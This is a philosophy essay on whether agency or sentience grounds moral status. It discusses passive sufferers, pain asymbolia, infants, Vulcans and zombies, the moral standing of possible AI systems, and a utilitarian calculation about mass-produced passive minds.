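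The Weather Watchers may be agents after all. Strawson meant to separate desire from outward behaviour, not from mental action, so a Weather Watcher might still count the days since the last frost. Wilcox treats mental arithmetic as intentional action. A counterexample to his claim therefore requires a mind without this ability, whose thoughts and hopes come and go as they do in a dream the dreamer cannot control. Such a mind still seems able to want sunshine, and if it can, agents are not the only beings with final desires.

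### Agony without any power to act

Suppose a mind also has no wants. It is in constant agony and cannot move, cry out, plan or even turn its attention from the pain. It has no projects for the pain to disrupt. A passer-by can end the pain by pressing a button, without sacrificing anything, and nobody else will ever know. Most people would probably think she has a reason to press it, and that the reason is what the pain is like for that mind.

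In *Sentience, Vulcans, and Zombies*, Shepherd offers an explanation for why feelings seem to settle the matter. Good and bad experiences "wear their value on their sleeve" because their value lies in what it is like to have them. He also describes a contrasting case, in which a cerebral organoid (a small piece of brain tissue grown in a laboratory) has formed something like a visual cortex and receives light through simple eye-like structures. It has vivid and varied visual experiences, but none of them feels good or bad. Shepherd thinks it would have no more interests than a plant.

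The organoid's passivity doesn't explain that verdict, as a defender of the agency requirement might hope. If agony were added to the stream of images, most people would change their verdict, although the organoid could do no more than before. The verdict depends instead on whether anything in its experience is good or bad. The organoid is also a problem for Strawson, who holds that the line between beings with experience and beings without it is "of supreme moral importance". He may be right, but he doesn't argue for it, and the organoid suggests that experience alone might not give a being any interests.

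These judgements deserve some suspicion. A reader who imagines agony probably imagines her own, including the wish for it to end and the effort to escape it. The sufferer in the example has neither, so the reader's sympathy may be for a being unlike the one described.

### Does pain include a wish that it stop?

The boldest reply is that no such sufferer is possible, because a pain is unpleasant only if the one feeling it wants it to end. This follows from the attitudinal, or desire, theory of pleasure and pain. The philosopher Heathwood has defended one of the most precise versions, in which a sensation is pleasant only if the person desires that very sensation while feeling it. On this view, someone who has looked forward to a dish all day but no longer wants it when they take the first mouthful gets no pleasure from the taste.

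The best argument for such theories is that pleasures feel so different from one another. People who compare how a hot bath and a good joke feel find little in common, so perhaps both are pleasant because people want the experience while they are having it. Ben Bramble tried to answer this argument in *The Distinctive Feeling Theory of Pleasure* (2013). He holds that all pleasant experiences share a feeling, which runs through each experience in small amounts rather than being a separate sensation with its own location, like an itch. He thinks this is why people miss it when they compare the bath with the joke.

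Felt-quality theories like Bramble's also fit how people explain their actions. A cook drops a hot pan because it hurts, and it sounds backwards to say that it hurts because she wants the feeling to stop. A desire theorist can reply that the heat causes a sensation, the sensation causes an aversion to it, and "it hurts" describes the two together. That is a possible reading of what the cook means, though hardly the obvious one, and the dispute remains unsettled.

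Someone can accept a felt-quality theory without accepting hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain are ultimately good or bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that writers have often combined a simple picture of pleasure with hedonist claims, especially in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. But the case of the passive sufferer depends only on agony being one of the bad things.

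Even if the desire theory is right, and the sufferer does want its pain to stop, it doesn't follow that the sufferer is an agent. For that, the defender also needs the theory of desire that the Weather Watchers call into question. Combining the two theories of pain with the two views of desire gives four possibilities:

| | Wanting something requires a disposition to act | Wanting something requires no such disposition |
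|---|---|---|
| **Pain is unpleasant because the sufferer wants it to stop** | A wholly passive being could not suffer | A passive being could suffer, and would want relief |
| **Pain is unpleasant because of how it feels** | A passive being could suffer without wanting relief | A passive being could suffer, with or without wanting relief |

The example counts against the agency requirement unless both doubtful theories are true. Even if they are, the disposition must be a disposition to act intentionally, since a disposition to flinch would not make a being an agent in Wilcox's sense.

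Holding both theories also has an odd result. In 1947 the anaesthetist Scott Smith let colleagues paralyse him completely with the active ingredient of curare, an arrow poison, and he reported afterwards that he had been conscious throughout. His case is consistent with the combined view, because the drug blocked his muscles but left his brain, and so his inclinations, intact. A hypothetical drug might instead act on the brain and remove every disposition to act on a pain. Someone who holds both theories must say, before any patient has tried it, that this drug would be a perfect painkiller, whereas a careful doctor would want to test whether it stopped the pain.

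Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, gives a further reason to doubt that pain implies agency. He argues that desires that involve feeling are quite distinct from goal states, though many philosophers confuse the two. If he is right, a being in pain may have a felt desire that the pain stop without having any goal.

### Pain that patients do not mind

Pain asymbolia may seem to settle the dispute between the two theories of pain. This rare condition usually follows damage to the insula, a region of cortex deep inside each side of the brain. Patients say that a pinprick hurts, and can often tell how strong the pain is, but they don't mind it. Some smile or laugh during the test. They don't pull their hand away, and many also don't react when someone threatens to hit them.

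Desire theorists can say that patients with asymbolia still have the sensation of pain but have lost the aversion that made it unpleasant. That fits the reports well, but so does Bramble's theory, which implies that the patients have lost the unpleasant feeling that normally accompanies the sensation. Asymbolia is a problem only for the cruder view that the sensation of pain is bad in itself.

Pain asymbolia does show that detecting an injury, and even calling it painful, is different from suffering. If the passive mind had only what asymbolia patients have, the passer-by would have little reason to press the button, so the thought experiment has to stipulate that the mind suffers. For the same reason, evidence that a simple creature or a piece of tissue registers damage would not be evidence that it suffers.

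Supporting a felt-quality theory would require a patient who suffers but does not want the suffering to stop. Asymbolia patients do not qualify, because they lack both the unpleasantness and the wish for it to stop. Nor does a stroke patient whom Markus Ploner and colleagues described in 1999. When they applied laser pulses to his affected hand, he felt no pain that he could locate or describe, but he reported a clearly unpleasant feeling that he wanted to avoid. The lack of known patients who suffer without wanting it to stop is only weak evidence against the theory, because such a patient would have no motive to mention the suffering to a doctor.

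Even the reports of asymbolia can be interpreted in more than one way. The philosopher Colin Klein has argued that the patients no longer care about their bodies in the ordinary way, which would explain why they are also unmoved by threats. On his interpretation, the fault lies in this loss of concern, not in the pain, so the condition is poor evidence about what makes pain unpleasant.

### Agency in thought, and duties to other people

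Someone who accepts that a passive sufferer is possible may still look for some agency in it. People in pain act mentally when they try to think of something else or count their breaths. Wilcox is right that a person with locked-in syndrome is an agent because of mental actions like these, and observers should be slow to conclude that a person who can't move is doing nothing. But the sufferer in the example cannot direct its thoughts, and Wilcox himself says that not all mental activity is done for a reason. A throbbing tooth draws a person's attention without her deciding to attend to it. Someone having a nightmare can be terrified while controlling nothing, and it isn't hard to imagine a mind whose whole life is like that.

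A defender of the agency requirement could lower the standard so that even recoiling inwardly from pain counts as an action. But then every being that suffers would be an agent, and the requirement would no longer keep large numbers of passive experiencers out of the utilitarian sum, which was one reason for wanting it.

The remaining reply is that people ought to relieve the pain but don't owe this to the sufferer. Wilcox similarly holds that people may have a duty to agents not to destroy forests and coral reefs, even though he thinks these have no moral status. This reasoning doesn't carry over well to pain. If the duty to relieve the agony were owed to onlookers who find it distressing, giving them a pill to make them forget would fulfil it just as well as ending the agony. The example also has no onlookers to whom the duty could be owed.

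Wilcox also allows that a reef might have some intrinsic value, such as beauty, which would give people a direct reason to protect it. One could similarly say that agony makes the world worse even though it happens to nobody who matters. This is a better reply because it explains why the passer-by should press the button when she is alone. But anyone who gives it concedes most of what the critic wanted, because a utilitarian who adds up everything that makes the world better or worse would have to put the agony back into the total, whether or not the sufferer counts as a moral patient.

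### Infants and people with profound cognitive disabilities

So far the examples have been invented, and a defender may distrust them for that reason. The argument from marginal cases uses real human beings. Its usual purpose is to defend animals, by pointing out that some humans have no greater abilities than some animals do, but an agency requirement is in trouble before animals come into it:

1. Some human beings lack a certain form of agency.
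2. Those human beings have moral status.
3. So that form of agency is not necessary for moral status.

The argument is very strong against views that require a demanding form of agency for moral status. If moral status required autonomy or moral agency, nobody could wrong a two-year-old or a person with advanced dementia. Few people who accept these consequences do so because they find them plausible.

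This argument is much weaker against a requirement of intentional action, because human beings who seem to do nothing often do a little. In a 1980 study, Anthony DeCasper and William Fifer gave newborns less than three days old a dummy wired to a tape recorder. The babies changed the rhythm of their sucking to hear their mother's voice rather than another woman's. This is some evidence that they were acting for a goal, though simple conditioning might explain it without beliefs or desires. The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker described children born without most of the cerebral cortex who smiled at familiar people and, in some cases, used switches to set off favourite toys. Such children have profound disabilities but may still be agents.

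Human beings who certainly fall below this level are harder to find. Infants born with most of the brain missing may never be conscious, so they aren't clear examples of feeling without agency. Late fetuses and some adults with severe brain damage might be, but it is unclear what they feel and what, if anything, they can do in thought. The argument is even weaker against a requirement of mere goal-directed behaviour, since a newborn's search for the breast may meet it. Someone who defends one of these undemanding requirements can therefore accept what nearly everyone believes about human beings. The passive sufferer remains a problem for them, because it is defined as lacking agency.

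Those who want a more demanding requirement usually argue that infants matter because they have the potential to become autonomous adults. But someone who may later qualify for a right does not normally have that right yet. A child who may one day be president cannot command the army now. The appeal to potential also fails for an infant with an incurable disease who has only a day to live. This infant has no prospect of becoming an autonomous adult, but its pain matters just as much.

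Appeals to kinship and species also cover people born with permanent cognitive disabilities, whom appeals to potential leave out. Parents have special duties to their own children, and perhaps human beings have special duties to one another. But it would also be wrong for a visitor from another planet, who was nobody's kin, to torture a human infant. Tibor Machan, a libertarian critic of animal rights, relied instead on what is normal for a kind of being. He said that a broken chair is still a chair, and likewise a human being who cannot reason still belongs to a kind that generally can. The philosopher James Rachels objected that, by this rule, a university should turn away a chimpanzee that had learned to read and write, because reading isn't normal for chimpanzees. It seems sensible to decide how to treat someone by looking at what that individual can do or feel. A defender could answer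 that being human matters in itself, as Christopher Grau has suggested. That might protect everyone the agency requirement threatened, but the protection would come from being human, not from agency.

The simplest solution is to require only an undemanding form of agency from the start, as Wilcox does. This avoids special pleading for human beings, but it also lets a great many animals meet the requirement, which Wilcox welcomes and Kant would not have. People who were drawn to the requirement because it seemed to explain the special worth of reasoning adults will need another explanation.

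### Being acted upon

Replies that appeal to potential or species membership both assume that a human being who cannot act is a defective case and needs a special reason to count morally. Reader (2007), in *The Other Side of Agency*, rejects this assumption. She argues that philosophers habitually equate persons with agents, and so treat people who are helpless or in need of others as less than full persons. She uses "patient" to mean anyone who is acted upon, which is broader than "moral patient".

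Her main argument is that agency always involves its opposite. A woman who lifts a cup feels its weight, and without that resistance she wouldn't be lifting it. Someone who can write a philosophy paper was once unable to, and could lose the ability. A person who chooses a school for her daughter chooses among the schools that happen to exist. Even the most independent adult depends on air, food and years of care from others. Reader concludes that being acted upon is as much a part of being a person as acting is.

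This is persuasive about people, but it doesn't show that a wholly passive being would matter. Even if every agent is also acted upon, something that is only acted upon might have no moral status. A stone is acted upon too. Reader adds that being a patient does not make someone an object, because the one who is acted upon remains a subject who knows and feels. If that is what separates a helpless person from a stone, then the person matters because they have experiences. She also says that the active and passive sides of life cannot exist apart, which, read strictly, would make a purely passive mind impossible. But her argument for this is that every action has both an agent and a patient. These can be two different beings, so the argument doesn't rule out a purely passive mind.

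Reader's account of endurance comes closest to describing a passive sufferer. She points out that many women facing violence can neither fight nor run away, though people often assume that anyone can do one or the other. The attacker is stronger, or the women have children to protect, so they endure it. In her view, endurance is not action, and a woman who endures is no less a person. But the women she describes also try to calm the attacker and shield their families, and they remember what happened, so by Wilcox's standard they are agents throughout.

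So her examples don't refute an undemanding agency requirement, and she doesn't offer them as a theory of who has moral status. They do make it harder to assume that a victim's claim on others depends on what she can still do. People usually think a wrong is worse when the victim is helpless to stop it. Reader also mentions the philosopher Eva Kittay, who compares her daughter Sesha, a good person who lacks many ordinary capabilities, with the very capable doctors who served the Nazis. The comparison is about how good people are, not about whose pain counts, but it gives a fair reason not to measure people by their abilities.

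## Can an agent that feels nothing matter morally?

Beings that can suffer but not act count against the claim that agency is necessary for moral worth. Whether agency is sufficient depends on whether agents with no good or bad feelings matter morally. If they do, anyone who adds up welfare has to decide what, if anything, can be good for them. If they don't, agency alone doesn't give a being moral status, and a utilitarian sum needs some further condition for including an agent.

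### Vulcans

The best-known imaginary agents of this kind are the Vulcans in Chalmers's *Sentience and Moral Status*, adapted from *Star Trek*. They are conscious but never feel pain, pleasure, happiness or sorrow. Unlike the television characters, who control their feelings, these Vulcans have none. They may still have projects, such as advancing science or helping their neighbours, because they judge these important and that judgement moves them to act.

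Chalmers knows of no human being like this, though some people partly fit the description. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who cannot feel pain, also feels little or no fear, anxiety or sadness, but she has plenty of good feelings. People with anhedonia, a condition associated with major depression, get little or no pleasure from anything.

Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous for a driver to kill a Vulcan to save an hour. He also thinks it would be wrong to kill five Vulcans to save one ordinary human, because a Vulcan's life matters about as much as a human's. If he is right, a being can have moral status without sentience.

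Hedonistic utilitarians get a different answer, because on their view a Vulcan's welfare is always zero. Its death therefore doesn't lower total welfare, whatever its moral weight. If the saved hour is worth 1 unit to the driver, killing the Vulcan raises the total by 1, and killing a thousand Vulcans for the same hour would raise it by the same amount. A utilitarian who wants to avoid this result has to find something other than feeling that makes a Vulcan's life go well, such as the success of its projects.

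Chalmers supports his judgement with an argument about people whose feelings are very faint, such as a woman whose greatest joy and worst misery are both barely noticeable. If her life matters as much as anyone else's, it is hard to see why losing that last trace of feeling would make such a difference. If her life matters much less, then placid people in general matter less than passionate ones, which Chalmers thinks is obviously false. The first half of the argument is weaker than it looks, because every threshold separates cases that differ only slightly. Chalmers is inclined to think that moral status requires consciousness, yet a creature that has one brief conscious thought in its life is hardly different from one that has none.

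Smithies, in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, argues that moral status requires the capacity for pleasure or displeasure, and he suspects that people who think Vulcans matter morally have not fully imagined them. A motorcyclist who survives a crash may be pleased to be alive even while an anaesthetic stops him from feeling his body. A Vulcan could not feel even that kind of pleasure. A Vulcan scientist would feel no eagerness to make a discovery, no satisfaction in making it and no disappointment if it turned out to be false.

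Smithies adds that killing Vulcans might be wrong even if they have no moral status. Destroying a rainforest to shorten a journey would be monstrous, but on his view the rainforest has no moral status, and destroying it is wrong because of how the loss affects beings that do. Chalmers replies that a Vulcan's death would be just as bad if it affected nobody else. Mogensen (2025) agrees in *Once More, Without Feeling*. He imagines someone killing Vulcans to provide treats for hamsters, in a world where no sentient being values the Vulcans, and still thinks it wrong. The comparison with rainforests therefore doesn't explain away the judgement that killing Vulcans wrongs them, and Smithies needs an independent argument that this judgement is mistaken.

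### From Vulcans to zombies

Philosophers use the word "zombie" for a being that functions like a conscious human but has no experience at all. Chalmers would save one conscious human rather than five zombies. He leans towards thinking that zombies have no moral status, although he finds it unclear whether one should sacrifice a whole planet of them to save a chicken. Smithies is more confident that zombies don't count, and he thinks that the best explanation excludes Vulcans too:

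1. A being has moral status only if things can be good or bad for it.
2. Nothing is good for a being unless the being has desires, or similar attitudes, that give it reasons to act.
3. These attitudes give it reasons only by disposing it to feel pleasure in what it wants.
4. Neither zombies nor Vulcans can feel pleasure.
5. So neither zombies nor Vulcans have moral status.

The link between a being's good and its attitudes is a version of what philosophers call the resonance constraint. In its best-known statement, Peter Railton said that a conception of someone's good would be alienated if that good could leave the person entirely indifferent. To support the constraint, Smithies describes the Blob, a creature that drifts along the ocean floor and has simple sensations and thoughts. It can notice that something is red, but it is indifferent to red things, to being conscious and to its own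 survival. Nothing anyone could do seems to make its life better or worse.

Smithies supports the claim that reasons depend on pleasure with an example from the philosopher Warren Quinn. A man is disposed to turn on any radio he finds switched off. He doesn't want to hear anything, and he gets no pleasure from doing it. His disposition explains why he turns radios on, but it gives him no reason to. Smithies thinks the man would have a reason if the thought of turning on radios pleased him.

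Quinn himself thought the man instead lacked the belief that turning on radios leads to something good. Vulcans have such beliefs about science and their neighbours. Smithies objects that a belief like this cannot be the original source of a reason. If nothing justifies the belief, it gives no reason to act, and if something does, the belief only passes on a reason that came from elsewhere. Chalmers answers that the same argument would count against justified beliefs about mathematics, which also have to start somewhere. Chalmers's answer seems right. People sometimes act on a judgement that something is worth doing while feeling nothing about it, and their actions still make sense.

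But if Smithies is wrong about pleasure, his challenge to Chalmers remains. Someone who wants to include Vulcans and exclude zombies has to name a property that Vulcans have and zombies lack, and explain why it matters. The obvious candidates sort the three imaginary beings differently:

| Proposed basis of moral status | The Blob | Vulcans | Zombies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any conscious experience | included | included | excluded |
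| Having aims and acting on them | excluded | included | included |
| Pleasure or displeasure | excluded | excluded | excluded |
| Conscious states that motivate action | excluded | included | excluded |

Chalmers tentatively accepts the first basis, and so is somewhat inclined to grant moral status even to a creature with only simple sensations. Luke Roelofs (2023) defends the last basis in *Sentientism, Motivation, and Philosophical Vulcans*. Roelofs argues that a being has moral status only if it has interests, that its interests must be able to motivate it, and that the relevant kind of motivation is conscious. Roelofs is unsure whether Vulcans are possible, but holds that if they are, their conscious judgements about what is worth doing are enough to give them moral status.

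This gives the answers that many people want, but Shepherd asks why the motivation has to be conscious. A pleasant or painful experience makes an obvious difference to whoever has it. But a Vulcan's conscious judgement that science is important feels neither good nor bad, and a zombie could make what looks like the same judgement and act on it in the same way. Roelofs replies that empathy with a zombie rests on a mistake, because zombies claim to have feelings they don't have. So Shepherd imagines a zombie Vulcan that doesn't claim to feel anything and asks others only to consider its goals and plans. He can find no good reason to owe empathy to the conscious Vulcan but not to the zombie one.

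There are two proposed explanations for the difference. Chalmers suggests, while calling the idea speculative, that things can be meaningful only to a conscious being, so consciousness makes it possible for success or friendship to be good for someone. Jonathan Birch has proposed that interests matter more morally when a being consciously experiences the events that help or harm them. Shepherd objects that consciously registering a neutral fact, such as that the sun is setting, seems to have no value. This objection isn't decisive, since something can be worthless alone and still be necessary for value. But neither proposal explains why experience that feels neither good nor bad should be what is needed.

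Smithies takes the similarity between Vulcans and zombies as a reason to deny that either matters morally. Someone more confident that Vulcans matter than that zombies don't could instead conclude that both do, and Shepherd is tempted to. He finds it compelling that a being that knows what is valuable and plans accordingly deserves a chance to carry out its plans, whether or not it is conscious.

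### Can frustrated aims be bad for an unconscious agent?

Shelly Kagan reached a similar conclusion in *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019), using a story that Shepherd quotes. A scientist captures a small robot and is about to cut it open when its mother rushes up and begs for its life. Both robots have no feelings. Kagan has no doubt that killing the child would be wrong, because the robots are agents with plans, desires and ambitions for the future. On this view, preferences and the ability to act on them can be enough for moral status.

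The philosopher Uriah Kriegel has the opposite reaction. He complains that Kagan's story is full of words such as "desperately" and "angry", which lead readers to imagine feelings that the robots don't have. This is a good objection. Without those words, the story is about a machine that has long-term plans involving a smaller machine and asks a scientist not to interfere with them. Stopping the scientist then seems less urgent, although that may only show how much people rely on emotional cues.

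Delon, in *Agential value*, an outline for a talk in 2023, offers an argument that depends less on such reactions:

1. All beings with welfare, and no others, have moral status.
2. Some things are good for a being because they advance its aims, or because they involve exercising its agency, as planning and exploring do. Frustrating its aims is bad for it.
3. A being can have aims, and act on them, without being sentient.
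4. So a being that is not sentient can have welfare and moral status.

Sentientists think that all and only sentient beings have moral status. Delon agrees with them that moral status protects a being's welfare, but disagrees about what welfare requires. He also accepts that all sentient beings have moral status, so for him a being can have it through either sentience or agency.

The argument could apply to actual animals. *Consider the agent in the arthropod* (Delon, Cook and colleagues, 2020) discusses insects, spiders and their relatives, whose sentience is in doubt. It proposes that an animal is an agent if it can represent a goal and act flexibly to reach it, and that thwarting such an animal's goal is bad for it even if it feels nothing. Physical forces push an air bubble up through water, but a honeybee chooses between alternatives and learns from the results, and an ant may avoid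 something it associates with an earlier injury.

The paper cites blindsight as evidence that flexible behaviour doesn't need experience. People with this condition have damage to the visual cortex but can detect the location or movement of objects they don't consciously see. This shows that a particular task can go on without experience, but not that a whole agent could manage without any, because people with blindsight are conscious of a great deal else.

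The harder question is whether success is good for an agent that doesn't feel it. Delon and colleagues point to theories on which a person's welfare depends on getting what she wants, not on feeling satisfied when she gets it. An example is Feinberg's man whose reputation suffers from lies he never hears about. But he cares about his good name and would be upset to learn of the lies, so the example doesn't show that the same holds for an agent that could never be upset about anything.

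Achieving an aim may also not always be good for the one who has it. Mogensen summarises Heathwood's argument about things people do only because they think they ought to. Suppose a man visits a disagreeable uncle out of duty, with no warm feelings about the visit. He achieves his aim, yet he seems to have sacrificed his own interests. This is easier to explain if the desires that matter for welfare must involve some positive feeling than if any aim will do. Delon can reply that success benefits the man slightly but the tedious afternoon harms him more. That reply is consistent, though it is hard to find the supposed benefit in the example. The problem is more serious for an ant that lacks feelings, because achieving its aims is the only thing that could make its life go well.

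François Kammerer (2022), in *Ethics Without Sentience*, attacks the other side of the comparison, the assumption that consciousness has a special moral importance. His argument begins from materialism, the view that the mind is wholly physical, and goes roughly like this:

1. Consciousness seems uniquely important because, when people attend to their own experiences, these seem radically different from everything else in nature.
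2. If materialism is true, experiences are physical processes, and they are not radically different from the unconscious processes that resemble them.
3. So if materialism is true, the main reason for thinking consciousness uniquely important is probably an illusion.

Kammerer can accept that pain is bad and still ask why a very similar process that lacks experience should matter so much less. Materialists can't easily answer this, even if they point out that a pain would be no less awful if it turned out to be a brain process, just as water is no less wet for being made of hydrogen and oxygen. Chalmers can avoid the question because he rejects materialism. Anyone who accepts Kammerer's conclusion needs another basis for ethics, and desires and aims are natural candidates. But his argument doesn't establish that they are the right ones, because removing a reason to care specially about consciousness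 doesn't give us a reason to care about the aims of an ant or a robot.

### Respect without welfare

Mogensen agrees with Smithies that nothing is good or bad for a being without feelings, but he thinks such a being can still have moral status. He relies on Quinn's distinction between two parts of morality. The morality of humanity is concern for how well others' lives go. "Humanity" here means being humane, so it covers animals as well as people. The morality of respect limits what people may do to rational agents, because those agents have authority over their own lives even when they use it unwisely. If a patient refuses an operation that would benefit her, the benefit is a reason to operate, but doing so would violate the morality of respect. The morality of humanity covers dogs, but on most accounts the morality of respect does not. Mogensen asks whether there could be a being covered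 only by the morality of respect.

His example is Artemis, who might be an alien or a robot. She reflects on what to do and acts on her conclusions. Her judgements about what is worthwhile are reasonably accurate and coherent, she knows enough about her circumstances to choose well, and nobody has implanted her values by manipulation. Mogensen takes these conditions to be enough for autonomy, and none of them mentions feelings. His argument can be put as follows:

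1. A being cannot have welfare unless it is capable of emotions, moods or other states that feel good or bad.
2. An autonomous being need not be capable of any such state.
3. So an autonomous being can lack welfare.
4. Some duties to people come from respect for their autonomy and not from concern for their welfare.
5. People would owe duties of this kind to an autonomous being that had no welfare.
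6. So such a being would have moral status.

Mogensen supports the claim about welfare by going through the main theories of welfare. Pleasure and happiness clearly involve feeling, and he argues that the desires and values that matter for welfare do too. One critic's counterexample is Stan, a lawyer who judges that moving to a small town would be good for him but is too burnt out to feel anything about it. Mogensen replies that Stan's exhaustion is probably hiding a fondness for small-town life. If Stan had plenty of energy and still became listless and glum on every visit, his belief that he would be better off there would look mistaken.

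Knowledge is a harder case because some philosophers think it is good for people whatever they feel. Mogensen suggests that Artemis might have only degrees of confidence and never full beliefs, and so might never know anything. This reply is strained and doesn't cover ordinary Vulcans, who presumably believe many things. But the case for Artemis's moral status doesn't depend much on it, because if knowledge is good for her, she has welfare, and few people would deny moral status to an autonomous being whose life can go better or worse.

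Mogensen's example of respect is a vegan whose housemate secretly adds small amounts of meat to her lentil stew. This is wrong whether she avoids meat for her health or for moral reasons, and whether the housemate is worried about her or thinks she needs protein to look after her sick mother. Respecting her therefore involves more than respecting her opinion about what is good for her. Similarly, murdering an unhappy old man doesn't seem less wrong than murdering a cheerful young one, even though the young man loses far more. Mogensen, following Jeff McMahan, explains this by saying that killing a person is wrong mainly because it violates her authority over her own life. If that is right, killing Artemis without her consent is wrong for the same reason.

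Extending this reasoning from people to Artemis is a considerable step, because everyone whose autonomy people now respect also has feelings. Perhaps respect is appropriate only because autonomous people have something to lose. Mogensen can answer that the vegan's claim doesn't seem to depend on whether she finds out or would mind. A committed utilitarian will object earlier in the argument, by denying that any duty is independent of welfare, and Mogensen acknowledges that he assumes some duties are.

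Even if the argument succeeds, it gives Artemis only a limited status. Someone who asks for money to buy food has a stronger claim to help than she would if she wanted the money for her church, even if she cares more about the church. Since nothing is good for Artemis, any help she asks for is like the money for the church. Others must not kill her or sabotage her projects, but they have little reason to help her complete them. Because her welfare is zero or undefined, she adds nothing to a sum of welfare, however much respect she deserves.

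The argument also requires autonomy, a far more demanding form of agency than Delon's. It doesn't support the claim that ants have moral status, or that rats would have it if they felt nothing.

### Points of view

Mogensen leaves open whether Artemis has to be conscious. Others think that without consciousness there is nobody to respect or benefit. Andrew Lee (2025) argues in *Consciousness Makes Things Matter* that consciousness is what makes something a welfare subject. van der Deijl (2025) develops this idea in *Sentientism and the Welfare Level View*, using "sentient" more broadly than usual to mean conscious. He argues that if there is something it is like to be a creature, then it is good, bad or neutral to be that creature, so it has a level of welfare. On his view, a creature whose experiences are all neutral has a welfare level of zero, whereas a robot without experience has no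 welfare level at all.

Van der Deijl compares two ways of using a limited resource. Engineers could install a module that makes an unconscious robot conscious and gives it a mostly pleasant life, or doctors could treat a conscious being who has never had a good or bad experience and give her the same sort of life. He thinks that choosing the robot would be unfair to the conscious being, who already exists as a subject and could have been better off, but that choosing her would not be unfair to the robot.

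The example works well for a robot that is merely a machine. It is less clear for a robot like Kagan's, which has pursued plans for years and says it wants to become conscious. Saying that this robot has no stake in the decision assumes that aims without experience don't give it one, which Delon denies. A total utilitarian would also find it hard to accept van der Deijl's verdict. If each option produces a life worth 10 units, the total rises by 10 either way, because a being at zero and a being with no welfare level both add nothing to the total beforehand.

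His view also has to include the Blob, since there is something it is like to be one. People who find it absurd that anything could be owed to a Blob will count this against the view. Van der Deijl thinks excluding such beings is too harsh. He describes Constanze, a woman with a medical condition that keeps the total value of her experiences at exactly zero. She surely has a claim to a cure, and he doesn't think it would matter if she had been in this state from birth.

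Someone could accept Mogensen's argument but still hold that only a conscious being's autonomy deserves respect. Mogensen worries that this resembles prejudice. If interfering with a conscious agent's choices wrongs it, but the same interference with an unconscious agent doesn't matter, the unconscious agent appears to be a victim of discrimination. But an unconscious agent can be a victim only if it can be wronged, which is the point in dispute.

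Another possibility is that every autonomous being is conscious, in which case the problem of unconscious autonomous agents does not arise. Mogensen considers several arguments for this. On global workspace theories, information becomes conscious when a central system makes it available to the mind's many specialised systems, and an agent that weighs all its reasons together may need such a central system. On higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious when the mind represents itself as being in that state, and an agent that reflects on its own desires has to represent them somehow. Both arguments are plausible, but Mogensen notes that an agent could have a unified outlook without a mind made of specialised parts, and that the kind of self-representation needed for reflection may not be the kind that produces experience.

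He is more drawn to an argument about rationality. A person who sees snow in the garden is justified in believing that it has snowed, and this seems to be partly because of how the garden looks to her. A person with blindsight who correctly guesses where an object is seems to lack that justification. If only experience can justify perceptual beliefs, an unconscious being that relied on its senses would not be rational enough to be autonomous. The blindsight case supports this argument less than it seems to, because the patient is guessing. A patient who had made ten thousand such guesses and found nearly all of them correct could reasonably trust the next one, and it seems that a robot that had tested its cameras as thoroughly could reasonably trust them too.

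If one of these arguments works, it rules out zombies as autonomous agents but not Vulcans, because Vulcans are conscious. It would show that moral status based on autonomy requires experience, but not that the experience must feel good or bad.

### Artificial agents

Some recent papers apply these arguments to AI systems. Chalmers thinks researchers have a clearer idea of how to build perception and reasoning into machines than of how to build in feelings, so the first conscious machines might resemble Vulcans. If moral status requires pleasure or pain, people could treat these machines as tools without wronging them. But if Chalmers is right that Vulcans have moral status, treating them this way could be a moral catastrophe.

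Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, go further and argue that a person need not be conscious. They start from Rawls's account of a person as someone with the capacities for a sense of justice and for forming, revising and pursuing a conception of the good. Rawls wanted an account that citizens with very different religions and philosophies could accept. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither capacity requires experience, and that it would be illiberal to add a requirement based on a disputed theory of the mind. On their view, a machine without any experience could therefore be a person and make claims of its own on others. They didn't believe that any AI system had both capacities when they wrote in July 2026, and they expected that developers would have to build them in deliberately.

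Their conclusion is about membership of a political community, which is narrower than moral status in general. Rawls's capacities also require much more than the ability to pursue a goal, so a very competent machine might still not qualify. They also don't think artificial persons should simply receive the rights human beings have. A program that can split into copies or merge with another may need different protections from a creature that lives once and dies.

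Paul Formosa and colleagues (2025) defend nearly the opposite position in a paper on agency, autonomy and moral patiency in AI. They allow that a future system without consciousness might become a limited kind of moral agent, able to make ethical decisions. But they think moral patients must be conscious, so they conclude that such a system might have duties to others even though nobody had duties to it.

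## Could cheaply made passive minds dominate a utilitarian sum?

Ending one passive mind's agony by pressing a button costs almost nothing. Counting such minds looks far more expensive if someone can manufacture them by the billion, because a utilitarian sum sets no limit on how many beings it includes or how heavily they outweigh everyone else. The worry runs as follows:

1. Pleasure makes an outcome better, whether or not the being that feels it can act.
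2. The value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's welfare, and an extra unit of welfare always adds the same amount.
3. Minds that feel pleasure but cannot act will one day be so cheap that they yield far more welfare per unit of resources than people do.
4. People ought to use resources in whatever way produces the greatest total.
5. So, once such minds are possible, people ought to turn their resources over to them, even if human beings have to go without.

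The first premise concerns experience that feels good. Bare consciousness like the Blob's might be worth nothing, however much of it there was.

Anyone who finds the conclusion intolerable can infer that the first premise is false and that only agents count. The parts of this argument come from several authors, but none of them seems to have drawn that inference. Wilcox bases his agency requirement on final desires, while the philosophers who worry about enormous numbers of small or artificial minds mostly debate whether to accept the result or give up some part of utilitarianism.

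### What a million units of resources would buy

Suppose, with invented figures, that a society has 1 million units of resources. Supporting one person takes 100 units and gives that person a welfare of 50. Making and running one passive mind takes 0.001 units and gives it a welfare of 1, which is mild contentment. If the society uses all its resources to support people, it can support 10,000 of them, for a total welfare of 500,000. If it uses them all on passive minds, it can make and run 1 billion, for a total welfare of 1 billion, which is 2,000 times as much.

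Each passive mind has only a fiftieth of a person's welfare, but that doesn't help the people. The result depends on welfare per unit of cost:

total welfare = resources × (welfare of each mind ÷ cost of each mind)

A unit of resources buys 0.5 units of welfare in people and 1,000 in passive minds. The ratio between them is 2,000 whether the society is a village or an empire. Changing the figures for the minds shows how much depends on this ratio:

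| | Cost of each | Welfare of each | Welfare per unit of cost | Total from 1,000,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 50 | 0.5 | 500,000 |
| Passive minds | 0.001 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| Costlier passive minds | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 250,000 |
| Fainter passive minds | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 100,000 |
| One giant mind | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

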